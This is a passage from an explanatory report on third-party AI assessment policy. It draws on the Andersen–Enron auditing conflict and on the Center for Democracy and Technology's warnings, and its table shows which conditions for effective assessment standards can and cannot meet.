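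Financial auditing never fully solved the problem of clients paying auditors, either. The forum post *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* cites Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron while also consulting for it. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work. The 2002 reforms barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, but the company still pays the auditor's fees.

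### What effective assessment needs besides standards

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) supports third-party assessment in principle but thinks the details can easily go wrong. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns of several ways a badly designed system could fail. Each warning implies a condition for effective assessment, and standards can meet only some of these conditions.

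| Condition implied by CDT's warnings | Is it a matter for standards? |
|---|---|
| Assessors examine the most consequential ways in which AI creates risk | Partly. A standard can list known risks, but researchers have to identify new ones |
| Assessors cover the harms that most affect people | Partly. A standard can require assessors to consult those people, but deciding which harms matter most is a political choice |
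| The system protects people more than it protects AI companies | Mostly not. It depends on liability law and on who chooses the auditor |
| The requirement is broad enough to change behaviour, unlike New York City's hiring law | No. Legislators decide whom a law covers |

The Center for Democracy and Technology uses "third-party AI assessment" for everything from checks on simple systems with one well-defined use to tests of complex models with many uses. Standards can do more for simple systems. A committee could list the main ways a tool for sorting job applications might harm someone, and consult applicants about them. It could not do the same for a general-purpose agent, because users may give it tasks that neither the developer nor the committee has thought of.
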